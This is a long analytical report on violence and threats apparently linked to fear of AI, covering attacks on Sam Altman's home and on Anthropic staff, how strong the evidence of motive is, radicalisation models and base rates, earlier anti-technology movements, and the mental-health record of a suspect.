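### Threats to Anthropic's staff

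The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that threats against AI companies were rising (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*). On 15 April, five days after the firebombing of Altman's home, a man got into Anthropic's lobby in San Francisco by following an employee who had swiped a badge. He showed a security guard an envelope with a top executive's name on it and said that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The article's account is based on records of the incident, which ended without violence or an arrest.

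The man appeared to be warning about someone else's threat. He may have heard of a real plan, imagined one after a week of news about Altman, or used a warning to frighten people. Each possibility would put the incident in a different category, but the published account does not establish which is right, and it does not mention extinction.

The other case that Ellis and colleagues describe, from the same month, was much more explicit. A man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly posted a threat to skin the children of the company's employees. He called this "punishment" for something he said had been stolen. His stated motive was a private grievance against one company. He might also have feared AI, but nothing in the post as reported suggests it.

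San Francisco police had responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to records the reporters saw. The article reports a surge in violent rhetoric and threats but only one "serious attempt at harm" in recent months. A threat can terrify a family even if the sender never acts on it. But these threats are of limited use for judging motives, because most were made public only as part of a total, with no account of what the senders wanted.

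### Data centres and the wider hatred of machines

Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots at the home of a city councillor in Indianapolis and left a note that read "no data centers". Lubrano, the scholar of anti-technology extremism, connects the shooting to a disputed construction project. In July, Omni still described the gunman as unknown.

The note is direct evidence of motive, and better evidence than any in the Anthropic lobby case. It concerns a data centre. Someone who objected only to the centre's effect on the neighbourhood would be satisfied if the company built it elsewhere, but someone who feared extinction would gain almost nothing from that. The gunman could have held both views, and with no suspect to question, the note is the only evidence of motive.

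Anger over matters such as data centres and jobs is far more common than fear of extinction, which is a reason not to assume that an attacker feared extinction when the evidence is thin. *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026) reports that local resistance blocked or delayed 20 data centre projects worth $98 billion in three months of 2025. It also cites a Gallup poll in which the share of Generation Z who felt angry about AI rose from 22 to 31 percent in a year. Gallup attributed the anger mostly to fears for entry-level jobs. After the attack on Altman's home, some people online blamed those who warn of extinction. Nolan accepts that the suspect's manifesto supports that explanation but argues that the surrounding hostility to AI was much broader.

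In Europe, the attackers tend to be motivated by an older opposition to technology. Lubrano lists several cases from the months around the attack on Altman. In early 2026, a group called Vulkangruppe burned power cables in Berlin and left thousands of people without electricity. The group had already carried out major sabotage against Tesla in 2024. A few days before the Indianapolis shooting, police in Rome detained a man who allegedly planned terrorist acts inspired by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. The suspect called for a return to life before civilisation and allegedly ran an Instagram page with more than 200,000 followers. On the night of the shooting, an anarchist cell allegedly sabotaged electrical facilities near Bourges, France, and cut the power to arms factories.

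Lubrano includes all of these cases in a rise in anti-technology violence. The Bourges case shows how much judgement that involves, because saboteurs who black out an arms factory may hate industrial technology or the arms trade, and the same damage would serve either purpose. None of these cases, as Lubrano describes them, involved a fear that AI would kill everyone.

### How many cases rest on fear of extinction?

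The table lists these incidents and rates the evidence of motive for each. The evidence is "strong" if it comes from the person's own words before or during the act, "moderate" if it comes from an account by prosecutors, a victim or a researcher that fits the known facts, and "weak" if it is little more than the choice of target or the timing.

| Date | Target | Harm done | Stated or alleged motive | Evidence for the motive | Legal outcome |
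|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2022 | Curtis Lind, landlord, California | Lind badly wounded; Emma Borhanian dead | Rent dispute | Moderate | Dao and Leatham charged; trial due January 2027 |
| Dec 2022 | Richard and Rita Zajko, Pennsylvania | Two dead | Family rift | Moderate | Michelle Zajko charged in June 2026; she denies it |
| 2024 | Tesla, Germany | Major sabotage | Opposition to technology | Moderate | No arrest in the account by Lubrano |
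| 17 Jan 2025 | Curtis Lind | One dead | Silencing a witness | Moderate | Snyder charged with murder |
| 20 Jan 2025 | Border Patrol agents, Vermont | Two dead | None stated | None | Youngblut pleaded not guilty; death penalty sought |
| Nov 2025 | A Stop AI member; reported threats to OpenAI staff | Assault on the member; office lockdown | Preventing extinction (threats); money (assault) | Strong for the belief, weak for a plan to kill | Kirchner missing; warrant for not attending court |
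| Early 2026 | Power cables, Berlin | Thousands without electricity | Opposition to technology | Moderate | No arrest in the account by Lubrano |
| Spring 2026 | Unspecified targets; arrest in Rome | None | Ideas of the Unabomber | Moderate | Suspect detained |
| 6 Apr 2026 | Councillor's home, Indianapolis | 13 shots fired | Opposition to data centres | Strong | Gunman unknown in July 2026 |
| 6 Apr 2026 | Electrical sites near Bourges | Power cut at arms factories | Anarchist; exact aim unclear | Weak | No arrest in the account by Lubrano |
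| 10 Apr 2026 | Altman's home and OpenAI's offices | Fire at a gate | Preventing extinction | Strong, though the defence blames illness | Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to state charges |
| 12 Apr 2026 | At or near Altman's home | Shot fired; nobody hurt | Unknown | None | Two people arrested |
| 15 Apr 2026 | Anthropic's lobby | None | Unknown; the man said he was giving a warning | None | No arrest |
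| Apr 2026 | Children of Anthropic staff | Threat only | Punishment for an alleged theft | Strong | Unclear |

Of the attacks in the table, only the one on Altman's home and OpenAI's offices clearly involved fear of extinction, and a jury has yet to decide who was responsible and what they intended. If threats are included, Kirchner's case is a second. No one at an AI company was reported injured in either case.

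Counting incidents by where the offenders came from, rather than why they acted, adds the four Zizian incidents. This raises the total from two incidents to six, and the number of deaths from zero to six. Those are all the deaths in the table, so a claim that fear of AI has already killed people depends entirely on including the Zizian incidents.

Counting by target also gives six incidents, but different ones: Kirchner's, the Indianapolis shooting and every incident at Altman's home or against Anthropic. Counting the incidents that Lubrano connects with anti-technology extremism gives a third set of six. Only the attack of 10 April appears on all three lists, so two people who agree that there have been "six anti-AI attacks" could mean almost entirely different events.

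Gazetteer SF reports that police have arrested several Stop AI members since 2024 for blocking AI offices and for other protests. The blockades outside OpenAI were non-violent, so counting them would not help anyone judge who is likely to hurt people. Adding the arrests to the attacks and threats would also make fear of extinction look like the most common motive.

Official records may not help much. Lubrano notes that no comprehensive global database of anti-technology attacks exists, and that existing databases often misclassify them. Many list even Kaczynski as an environmentalist. A better database would record the offender's beliefs, the target and the evidence connecting the two separately, so that belief in AI doom was not automatically treated as the motive for everything a believer did.

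Errors of this kind can also hide cases. The threats in the San Francisco police records may include some from people who feared extinction, and the two suspects arrested after the shot near Altman's home may turn out to have had a motive connected with AI. The lobby incident became public only three months after it happened, when reporters saw the records. Because of such delays, the table is a poor guide to the second half of 2026, and the lack of incidents after April is not evidence that the threats stopped.

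## How does a fear about the future turn into violence, and how often?

Polls suggest that well over a hundred million Americans are at least somewhat afraid that AI could end humanity, yet only two known cases of violence or threats clearly involve that fear. It may have helped motivate Daniel Moreno-Gama and Sam Kirchner, but something else must separate them from everyone who shares it and hurts nobody. Researchers have spent decades studying what separates violent from nonviolent supporters of other causes, mostly among jihadists.

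### Opinions and actions

Radicalisation is the process by which a person comes to support or use violence for a cause. McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) argue in *Understanding Political Radicalization* that this definition should be split in two, because coming to hold an extreme opinion is psychologically different from coming to commit an extreme act. They draw a separate pyramid for each.

People who don't care about the cause form the base of the opinion pyramid. Sympathisers, one level up, believe in the cause but do not justify violence. Justifiers, above them, do justify it, and people at the top feel a personal moral duty to use it. The action pyramid runs from people who do nothing, through activists who stay within the law and radicals who break it, to terrorists, whose illegal acts target civilians. People can skip levels, and a person's place in one pyramid does not determine their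 place in the other.

Wynd Kaufmyn, the retired teacher who went to jail for blocking OpenAI's doors, counts as a radical on the action pyramid because she broke the law. Nothing she is known to have said puts her above the sympathisers on the opinion pyramid. In January 2026, Moreno-Gama may have ranked higher on the opinion pyramid than on the action pyramid. He had done nothing worse than post on forums, but in his interview he declined to rule out violence. Someone who only believes that AI will probably kill everyone is a sympathiser at most, because that belief does not include a justification of violence.

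Plenty of evidence shows that opinions are a poor guide to behaviour. McCauley and Moskalenko cite a 1969 review which found that attitudes usually had little or no relation to what people did. The gap between attitudes and actions is widest for extreme acts. For example, about 45 percent of college students report suicidal thoughts, but only 5 percent ever attempt suicide.

McCauley and Moskalenko use polls of Muslims in the United States and Britain to estimate how often radical ideas lead to terrorism. At least 5 percent of respondents said that suicide bombing in defence of Islam was sometimes or often justified, which works out at about 50,000 adults in each country. Perhaps hundreds of people had taken part in jihadist violence, so McCauley and Moskalenko conclude that 99 percent of people with radical ideas never act on them. *Effectiveness of Educational Programmes to Prevent and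 Counter Online Violent Extremist Propaganda*, the plan for a research review, also puts the share of radicalised people who carry out violence below 1 percent.

The 99 percent figure is rough because it comes from dividing one estimate by another, not from tracking what 50,000 people did. If polls exaggerate how many people justify violence, those who really do justify it must be more likely to act than the figure implies. Even after a large correction, though, most of them would not act.

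Conversely, many people join in violence without holding radical ideas, out of revenge, love for a friend who is already involved, a wish for status or a need to escape their own problems. Others become violent through a series of small steps. Groups can push their members further when they compete with a rival or split over tactics. Kirchner's history fits some of this. He left a law-abiding group for one that blocked doors, and then, by Stop AI's account, renounced non-violence during a quarrel over money. But Kaufmyn and Guido Reichstadter took the same steps as far as the blockades and went no further, so joining blockades does not necessarily lead people to renounce non-violence.

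Lone actors are harder to explain with the two pyramids because no friend or group draws them into violence. McCauley and Moskalenko think there may be two types. The "disconnected-disordered" attacker has a grievance, few social ties, mental health problems and some experience with weapons, and resembles a school shooter more than a soldier. Their example is Theodore Kaczynski. The "caring-compelled" attacker is a normal, socially connected person who feels unusually strong sympathy for victims. Their example is Clayton Waagner, who turned against abortion clinics after holding the body of his stillborn granddaughter and later closed clinics across the United States with anthrax threats. They admit that people like Waagner are a problem for their model, because in these cases a strongly felt opinion does seem to lead directly to action.

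Fear of extinction could plausibly produce attackers of the caring-compelled type, because the expected victims include everyone the believer loves. Moreno-Gama came across as worried and talkative in his interview, which fits that type better than his lawyers' account of a mental health crisis does. There is too little published evidence to place him in either category.

A good test would compare violent and peaceful people who share a cause. Researchers rarely manage this, but in 2010 Bartlett, Birdwell and King compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 radicals who had stayed peaceful. According to McCauley and Moskalenko, both groups distrusted the government and felt shut out of society. The peaceful radicals were more likely to have been to university, held a job and taken part in political protest, while the terrorists had a shallower understanding of Islam. The AI cases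 do not fit the idea that protest keeps people peaceful, since Kirchner led protests and Moreno-Gama had joined a lawful campaign two years before the attack, but two cases are too few to overturn the finding or establish a new one.

### Four conditions for violence over a future harm

Most grievances are about an injury that has already happened, such as a lost job or a poisoned river. A theory in terrorism studies, which builds on Lubrano's three kinds of grievance, describes four conditions under which a person could turn violent over an injury that has not happened yet. The person expects a catastrophe, thinks there is little time left to prevent it, believes that governments and courts cannot or will not act, and can name somebody responsible.

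The theory is explicitly a framework for thinking, based on history and a few early cases. It does not test a hypothesis or predict how many attacks will follow. Under the theory, the four conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so meeting all of them would not show that a person was dangerous. Each condition needs checking against what is known about the two men.

There is strong evidence that both men expected a catastrophe. Unlike somebody who has lost a job to a machine, somebody who fears extinction has only an argument to point to, so on this theory their willingness to act depends on how convincing they find it. That link is theoretical. The theory also implies that such attackers will choose the targets that would delay the technology most. The attack on Altman's home fits this poorly, because a fire at a gate would not delay the technology, and the document that officers took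 from Moreno-Gama presents the attack as an example to others.

**Little time left.** The theory emphasizes speed. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within months, while laws, courts and safety standards take years to change. The evidence that a deadline mattered to the two men is a few remarks. For example, a friend recalled Kirchner saying it was too late for non-violence, and Moreno-Gama referred to "impending extinction". These remarks fit the theory well, but Kaczynski kept up his campaign for 17 years without any such deadline, so anti-technology violence can occur without urgency.

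**Institutions that seem closed** are the condition with the best support from research on other movements. Donatella della Porta studied left-wing, right-wing, Basque nationalist and jihadist underground groups and found that violence grew out of escalating conflict, especially where peaceful activism was failing or the authorities suppressed it. For AI, the evidence is mixed. Kirchner seems to have given up on peaceful methods, but Moreno-Gama was still proposing regulation in January, and nothing published explains what changed his mind.

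The risk of violence here depends on whether a person thinks the institutions are closed, and that belief can change. By September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI had all said it was time to pace AI development, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). President Trump rejected a ban. If the theory is right, visible progress like the bill and the executives' statements should make violence less likely, though a campaigner hoping for a treaty might see only another refusal.

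**Somebody to blame.** Many of the harms people attribute to AI have no obvious culprit. When software replaces a worker, no executive chose that worker, and the theory holds that people may then turn on whoever is most visible. People who fear extinction can identify someone to blame more easily, because a few companies build the most capable models, and their chief executives are famous and have themselves said that the technology might kill everyone. The evidence is clearest for this condition, since Moreno-Gama allegedly carried a list of executives, board members and investors. But someone who blames executives may instead want them taken to court, as Kirchner did with OpenAI's executives in 2024.

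The theory is weak because its conditions are so common. Many climate campaigners expect a catastrophe, say little time is left to prevent it, think governments have failed and can name the oil companies they hold responsible. Very few of them have tried to kill anyone. Even if every attacker meets the conditions, they don't help identify who will attack, so the theory relies on models such as McCauley and Moskalenko's to explain the last step to violence.

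The theory also includes an AI researcher who comes to believe that they have helped to build something catastrophic, loses faith in the company and the government, and sabotages the work. There is no documented case of an AI researcher committing or planning political violence. The nearest comparison is with Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning, who leaked secrets after losing faith in the US institutions they worked for. The argument for expecting sabotage rather than leaks from an AI researcher is that leaking only helps if the public has time to respond. Someone who thinks that time has run out and the harm cannot be undone therefore has more reason to turn to sabotage.

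The argument is coherent, but insiders have so far behaved differently. Jacob Coxon resigned and went public, Evan Hubinger backed him and kept his job, and more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies petitioned the government. Researchers at these companies can get the attention of journalists and legislators far more easily than a part-time pizzeria worker in Texas. If the theory is right, this should make them less likely than outsiders to conclude that nobody will listen.

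### How many believers turn violent?

The base rate of violence among people who fear extinction from AI is the number of violent cases divided by the number of people who hold the fear. The number of cases is small and fairly well known, but the number of people depends heavily on what counts as holding the fear.

Quinnipiac University's national poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released on 30 September 2026, found that 73 percent of US adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. This included 38 percent who were very concerned and 35 percent who were somewhat concerned.

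The U.S. Census Bureau's *Populations in All Age Groups Growing in the South* (2026) estimates that the United States had 341.8 million residents in July 2025, of whom 72.0 million were under 18. That leaves 269.8 million adults, and 73 percent of them is about 197 million people.

One attack among 197 million worried adults is a rate of about 0.0000005 percent. Adding Kirchner's case doubles it to one in 98 million.

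This figure makes believers look less violent than they are, because most of those 197 million people do not believe what Moreno-Gama believed. The poll asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, and a person can say yes while thinking it very unlikely. Quinnipiac University also found that 52 percent of adults worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Many of the 73 percent may therefore have had terrorists or governments in mind.

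Polls also allow narrower counts. In the same survey, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety, which is close to what pause advocates ask for. The Blaze reports a Politico poll from the same month in which 17 percent said that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. In Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 27 percent of registered voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but most of them, 25 percent of all voters, did not rank AI among their two most important issues. That leaves about 2 percent, or roughly 60 of the 3,008 people in the sample, who both thought extinction likely and ranked AI that high.

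Committed activists are the narrowest group, and there is no good public count of them. The last two rows of the table use round numbers, chosen only to illustrate the arithmetic. The other rows apply each poll's percentage to all 269.8 million adults, although Jain's poll covered only registered voters.

| Who counts as a believer | Number of people | Rate with one case | Rate with two cases |
|---|---|---|---|
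| Somewhat or very concerned about human survival (73%) | 197 million | 1 in 197 million | 1 in 98 million |
| Want development stopped until safety can be evaluated (30%) | 81 million | 1 in 81 million | 1 in 40 million |
| Say AI will almost certainly destroy humanity (17%) | 46 million | 1 in 46 million | 1 in 23 million |
| Think extinction likely and rank AI as a top issue (about 2%) | 5.4 million | 1 in 5.4 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
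| Committed activists, if there are 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Committed activists, if there are 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |

With one case, moving from the definition of a believer at the top of the table to the one at the bottom raises the rate by a factor of 197,000. Nothing else in the calculation matters nearly as much. The true rate could be five or six times higher than the table gives, because even if a period like this averaged between five and six attacks, there would be about a one in 40 chance of seeing no more than one. A court might also decide that Moreno-Gama did not do what prosecutors allege, or police files might contain cases that nobody has published, but each of these would shift the answer only a little.

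Which rows of the table are most useful depends on the purpose. For someone who wants to know whether to fear a neighbour who worries about AI, those are the top rows. The rows for activists are more relevant to people who run campaign groups, because both men had spent time in those groups. But the narrow rows can mislead, because we chose to count activists after learning that both men had been activists. If both had been dentists, we could have calculated an alarming rate for dentists. The more narrowly we define a group around known cases, the more dangerous its members look, and counting only the people on Stop AI's chat server would produce a higher rate still.

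A fairer test would compare the rate of violence among activists with the rate among similar people who are not activists. Both men were in their twenties. *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025*, a report on an annual national survey, notes that being young and being male are each associated with greater support for political violence and greater willingness to take part in it. Some young men in any group of 10,000 will commit violence in a given year for reasons unrelated to the group. Nobody has made this comparison for AI campaigners, so the activist rows cannot show that the belief, or the campaigning, makes violence more likely.

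Even at the highest rate in the table, belief is nearly useless for finding attackers. A security team that investigated all 1,000 activists in the bottom row would spend time on 998 people who posed no danger. But a tiny rate per believer can still put a few people at serious risk. Almost all of this anger is directed at perhaps a dozen well-known executives, and the one attacker among 197 million worried people reached Altman's gate.

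The number of attacks could also rise as the movement grows, even if no believer becomes more dangerous. If two in every 10,000 committed activists turned violent, a movement of 10,000 would produce two cases and a movement of 100,000 would produce 20. This assumes that newcomers are as likely to turn violent as the people who joined first. They might well be less likely to, since small, unpopular causes tend to attract unusual people and have to recruit more ordinary ones to grow.

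### What happened in earlier movements

Kaczynski shows how much harm one person can do. Over 17 years he used 16 bombs to attack people he saw as representatives of the technological system, including computer scientists, geneticists and airline executives, killing three people and injuring 23. He began without an escalating movement behind him or a police crackdown to provoke him. His attacks stopped because the authorities arrested him in 1996, shortly after he forced the publication of his manifesto by threatening more bombings. His influence grew later. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism*, an article on a homeland security news site, quotes him as saying that only since 2011 had people put substantial time into research for him.

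Kaczynski would count as a single case in the base rate table, which is a reason not to take too much comfort from low counts of attackers. Police arrested Moreno-Gama within hours, but an attacker who was harder to catch could have done far more harm without changing any number in the table.

The radical environmental and animal rights movements were larger and much less deadly. HSToday counts more than 189 acts of vandalism and arson by the Animal Liberation Front and the Earth Liberation Front over three decades, and no deaths. Another count gives 239 significant arsons or bombings by the Earth Liberation Front alone between 1995 and 2010. The FBI estimated at least 600 criminal acts between 1996 and 2002, which caused over $43 million in damage. These totals differ because they cover different groups, years and kinds of crime. Arson can kill people even when the arsonist doesn't intend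 it, so luck must have helped prevent deaths, but HSToday also credits both groups with taking care not to kill.

From the 1980s to the 2000s, some animal rights extremists sent letter bombs to individual researchers and intimidated them and their families, and several researchers gave up their field. The attackers included the Animal Rights Militia and a British cell that called itself the Justice Department. HSToday connects neither group with a death. Before these attacks began, activists had argued that laws protecting animal research were illegitimate and that a higher duty allowed action against researchers. Anyone who thinks AI developers are risking everyone's lives could make a similar argument.

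HSToday attributes the decline of this violence in the United States to the crackdown on domestic terrorism after the 11 September 2001 attacks, especially the FBI's Operation Backfire from 2004 to 2008. The timing fits, but the change in public mood after 2001 may have discouraged recruits regardless of what the FBI did.

Like people who fear extinction from AI, opponents of nuclear power were trying to prevent a catastrophe that had not happened, and some were scientists and engineers who understood the technology. In 1977 French police broke up protests against the Superphénix reactor at Creys-Malville, killing one protester and wounding more than 100 others. Dieter Rucht, a sociologist who compared anti-nuclear movements in different countries, found that such force pushed movements that had begun peacefully towards sabotage. Governments that talked to their opponents early and made concessions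 avoided the worst sabotage.

In 1982, a Canadian group known as the Squamish Five bombed a factory that made guidance parts for cruise missiles, because they saw the missiles as a threat to human existence. This may be the closest precedent for violence motivated by fear of human extinction. Fear of nuclear war was widespread at the time, but very few people carried out bombings because of it.

Several writers have predicted that the climate movement would turn violent. HSToday cites a 2017 article in *Foreign Policy* which forecast that "the next wave of extremists will be green". Since then Andreas Malm has argued for destroying property in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline*, and the group Deep Green Resistance has gone further, advocating sabotage and assassination. HSToday's evidence for a new wave in the United States is mostly such rhetoric. Sabotage in Europe has been more serious. In January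 2026 Vulkangruppe attacked Berlin's power supply and cut off more than 45,000 homes and four hospitals, but the group objects to capitalism and surveillance as well as to environmental damage. Despite a decade of warnings about the end of a liveable planet, few people have attacked others to prevent it, though a great many have protested.

Fear can also lead people to destroy property with hardly any organised movement behind them. In the spring of 2020 a false rumour spread online that 5G phone masts were linked to Covid-19, and people in Britain destroyed about 90 masts that year. They had no real manifesto or long history of failed campaigning, but they had heard a frightening claim about their own health, and there were masts nearby. The attacks were almost entirely on property.

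Violence escalated after police attacked a crowd at Creys-Malville, but declined after Operation Backfire, which targeted people suspected of arson and other attacks. The difference probably lies in whom the authorities used force against. Isolation also seems to make groups more extreme. Della Porta found that underground cells cut off from their sympathisers justified more and more violence. Individualists Tending Toward Wildness, a Mexican group that began by sending bombs to nanotechnology researchers in 2011, became more extreme after Kaczynski and other radicals disowned it.

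AI protesters in the United States have faced nothing like the policing at Creys-Malville. Kaufmyn's sentence was 14 days. If harsh policing is what usually turns movements violent, the AI campaigns lack that trigger, and the few attackers they produce are more likely to resemble Kaczynski, who acted alone and for his own reasons, than the Earth Liberation Front.

### Imitation and the killing of Brian Thompson

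An attacker can also learn from someone who acted for an unrelated cause. In December 2024 a gunman killed Brian Thompson, chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in New York. Prosecutors charged Luigi Mangione. The manifesto attributed to him blames the healthcare industry and does not mention AI. Admirers raised money for his defence and sold merchandise with his face on it.

Lubrano notes reports that Mangione inspired Moreno-Gama, and warns that the attack on Altman could inspire others. The best evidence that Mangione inspired him is Moreno-Gama's own remark about "Luigi-ing" chief executives. The killing interested Moreno-Gama because so many people had excused it.

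Another accused man seems to have drawn the same lesson. In April 2026, the month of the attack on Altman, someone burned down a 1.2-million-square-foot warehouse in Ontario, California, causing an estimated $500 million in damage. Federal prosecutors accuse Chamel Abdulkarim, who worked there, of setting the fire and say he filmed himself complaining about his pay. In a recorded phone call, he allegedly compared the fire to the Thompson killing and said that "a lot of people are going to understand". The case has no connection with AI, but it makes it more plausible that the public reaction to Thompson's death motivates imitators more than the killing itself does.

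The role of imitation is easy to overstate. A famous killing may give a person who is already considering violence a method, a name for it or the hope of an audience, but it is much harder to establish whether it creates new attackers. HSToday repeats a report that Mangione gave Kaczynski's manifesto four stars on a book review site. A great many people have read that manifesto without harming anyone, so the review does not establish a chain of influence from Kaczynski through Mangione to Moreno-Gama.

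About a week after the killing of UnitedHealthcare's CEO, Emerson College asked voters whether it was acceptable. Among those aged 18 to 29, 41 percent called it somewhat or completely acceptable, 40 percent called it unacceptable and 19 percent were neutral, according to Colorado Politics' *Plurality of young voters believe UnitedHealthcare CEO killing was justified* (2024). Acceptance fell to about 23 percent among people in their thirties, 13 percent among those in their forties, and 10 percent or less in every older group. Across all ages, 68 percent found the killing unacceptable and 17 percent acceptable, according to Axios' *41% of young voters say UnitedHealthcare CEO killing "acceptable"* (2024).

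The figure for young voters comes from a small number of people. Emerson College Polling's *Majority Think Tariffs Will Hurt US Economy* (2024) reports a sample of 1,000 registered voters and an overall margin of error of about three points. If 150 of them were under 30, the margin for that group would be about eight points, and the true figure could be from the low thirties to the high forties. Even the bottom of that range is well above the figure for older voters, so the age gap is probably real.

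A more serious objection is that polls of this kind exaggerate support for violence. In *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022) studied survey questions about violence between supporters of rival parties. Existing estimates put support at 18.5 percent, while their own median estimate was 2.9 percent. Both figures are taken from a quotation of the study in Defusing American Anger's *Many people hugely overstate Americans' support for political violence*.

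Part of the gap comes from respondents who are not paying attention. Earlier surveys offered no way to answer "I don't know", so people with no interest in politics picked something at random. UC Santa Barbara's *A Threat Reconsidered* explains that researchers counted four of the five answers on the usual scale as accepting violence, so a person who answered at random had an 80 percent chance of being recorded as a supporter. Vague questions made the problem worse because respondents had to guess what kind of violence the pollster meant.

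Later research also found little support for political violence. *Uncommon and nonpartisan* reports that only 3 percent of Americans supported assault for partisan reasons, 2.4 percent arson and 1.7 percent murder. *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), from Ohio State's IDEA, reports that when Ryan Kennedy's team used AI to ask people follow-up questions about their answers, it too found far fewer supporters of violence than recent polls had.

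Some surveys give higher numbers. *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* reports that in 2024, 26.2 percent of respondents thought violence was usually or always justified to advance at least one of 17 political aims. The length of the list may explain some of the difference. A person who rejects violence for 16 aims and accepts it for one counts towards the 26 percent, and careless respondents have 17 chances to tick the wrong box. But the list may also identify people who would never support killing a political opponent but would accept violence for something they care about more.

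The criticism by Westwood and colleagues applies only partly to the poll on Thompson. Emerson asked about a real and widely known killing, so respondents did not have to guess what violence meant, and it recorded neutral answers separately instead of counting them as acceptance. Careless answers could still have raised the 41 percent figure, and some young people may have used the question to express anger at insurers. *Most Americans blame insurance profits and coverage denials alongside killer* (Sanders, Murphy and Thomson-Deveaux, 2024) reports a separate poll from the time, in which most Americans said that insurers' profits and refusals to pay claims shared responsibility for Thompson's death. People can blame an industry for provoking a murder without approving of it, and approving of a stranger's murder in a survey is very different from committing one.

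An attacker who hopes for an audience, however, acts on what he thinks other people believe. *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2026) calls for more attention to how people perceive mass opinion, because that perception can encourage or discourage political violence. A young man might read a headline saying that two in five people his age accept the killing of a chief executive, then see a comment under the news about Altman, quoted by Lubrano, that "this should be a nightly occurrence". He could easily conclude that an attack would make him a hero. Most people would not see him as one, and the headline would have helped to mislead him.

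## How strong is the evidence that mental illness played a part?

Daniel Moreno-Gama probably had a mental disorder when he allegedly attacked Sam Altman's home. It is much less clear how far that disorder explains what he is accused of doing. Nearly everything the public knows about his condition comes from his lawyers and parents, and the defence has not released most of the medical evidence. No clinical evidence is public about Sam Kirchner, the Stop AI co-founder who vanished in November 2025.

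### The record on Moreno-Gama

Four days after the attack, Deputy Public Defender Diamond Ward told reporters that her client was in a mental health crisis when it happened and that he is autistic (Rodriguez, 2026, *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home*). His parents said that he had been suffering "recently from a mental illness crisis" and that they had been trying to get him effective treatment (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*). The public defender's office released the parents' statement, so it is not independent of the defence.

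At the bail hearing in May, Ward said Moreno-Gama had sought treatment for problems that included psychosis, had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis, Courthouse News reported. The February date matters most because it was two months before the attack, when he faced no criminal charges and so was unlikely to be inventing symptoms for a jury. But Ward did not say what the psychiatrist concluded at the time, and a diagnosis of depression would support her account much less than a diagnosis of psychosis.

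Prosecutors could not check the doctor's findings. Assistant District Attorney Heather Trevisan complained that most of the report she received was blacked out. Ward answered that the defence had handed over what it intended to use, and that prosecutors had no right to more until 30 days before trial. Ward may be right about the law, but the redactions mean that outsiders have seen only what helps her client.

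The judge had agreed a week earlier to Ward's request for a mental health evaluation, and AP reported that a hearing later in May would discuss the results. News reports up to December 2026 do not include the results. At the hearing on 8 July, the court heard that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that qualifies him for diversion, a scheme that replaces prosecution with treatment. Ward said afterwards that the defence was not seeking diversion at that time and that Moreno-Gama was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco. The diagnosis could have come from the evaluation in May, from the psychiatrist he saw in February or from an expert hired by the defence.

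Ward says he was in acute psychosis, an episode in which a person loses touch with reality, for example through delusions or hallucinations. She has not said publicly what he saw, heard or believed that was unreal, which is the largest gap in her account. A fear that AI will kill everyone would not be enough to show psychosis, because Geoffrey Hinton and many other people who show no sign of it have the same fear.

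Prosecutors emphasise the planning, and Matt Cobo, acting head of the FBI's San Francisco office, called the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious". Weeks of preparation are evidence against a sudden loss of control, but weaker evidence against psychosis, because a person can hold a delusion for months and act on it methodically. Any psychosis must either have lasted through those weeks or begun after he had already decided to act, in which case it would explain much less.

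His January interview with Andy Mills is consistent with either side's account. He argued coherently and thought that killing Altman would achieve nothing. However, the recording is edited and predates his first reported visit to the psychiatrist. He could have become ill after the interview or changed his mind.

### What courts decide about mental illness

Lawyers can raise a defendant's mental health in several ways, and none of them requires a court to find out what caused the act.

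Mental health diversion comes closest to a legal test of whether mental illness played a part in an offence. Under California law, a judge may pause a prosecution while the accused gets treatment, and dismiss the charges if the treatment goes well. In January 2026 a judge in Yolo County granted diversion to a person accused of domestic violence, after finding that the diagnosis was less than five years old, that the disorder was a significant factor in the offence and that treatment was working. The evidence that the disorder contributed to the offence was thin. The alleged victim thought the illness explained the threat, and the defence lawyer argued that there was no reason to believe the symptoms had not played a role (Davis Vanguard's *Mental Health Diversion Granted in Yolo County Domestic Violence Case* (2026)).

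Little evidence may be needed because, since 2023, California judges have had to presume that a diagnosed disorder was a significant factor in the offense unless there is clear and convincing evidence that it was not. The law covers almost every disorder in the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, including autism, with a couple of named exclusions. The announcement in July therefore does not establish that Moreno-Gama's qualifying diagnosis was a psychotic illness or that it caused the attack.

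A qualifying diagnosis doesn't guarantee diversion either. In June 2026, another Yolo County judge refused it to an armed robbery suspect who had spent about five months in treatment. The judge accepted that the suspect seemed to be improving, but no qualified expert had stated that the symptoms would respond to treatment (Davis Vanguard's *Yolo County Judge Denies Mental Health Diversion Request Despite Ongoing Treatment* (2026)). In August, a Norwalk judge cited the charges and a history of violence in refusing diversion to a man whom a court-ordered expert had diagnosed with a schizophrenia spectrum disorder (Davis Vanguard's *Norwalk Judge Rejects Mental Health Diversion, Disputes Defense Claim of Schizophrenia* (2026)). An appeal court also cancelled diversion for a man charged with racially motivated attacks in Santa Monica, and the state's highest court declined to review that decision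 (*CA Supreme Court Refuses to Review Hate Crime Ruling* (2026)).

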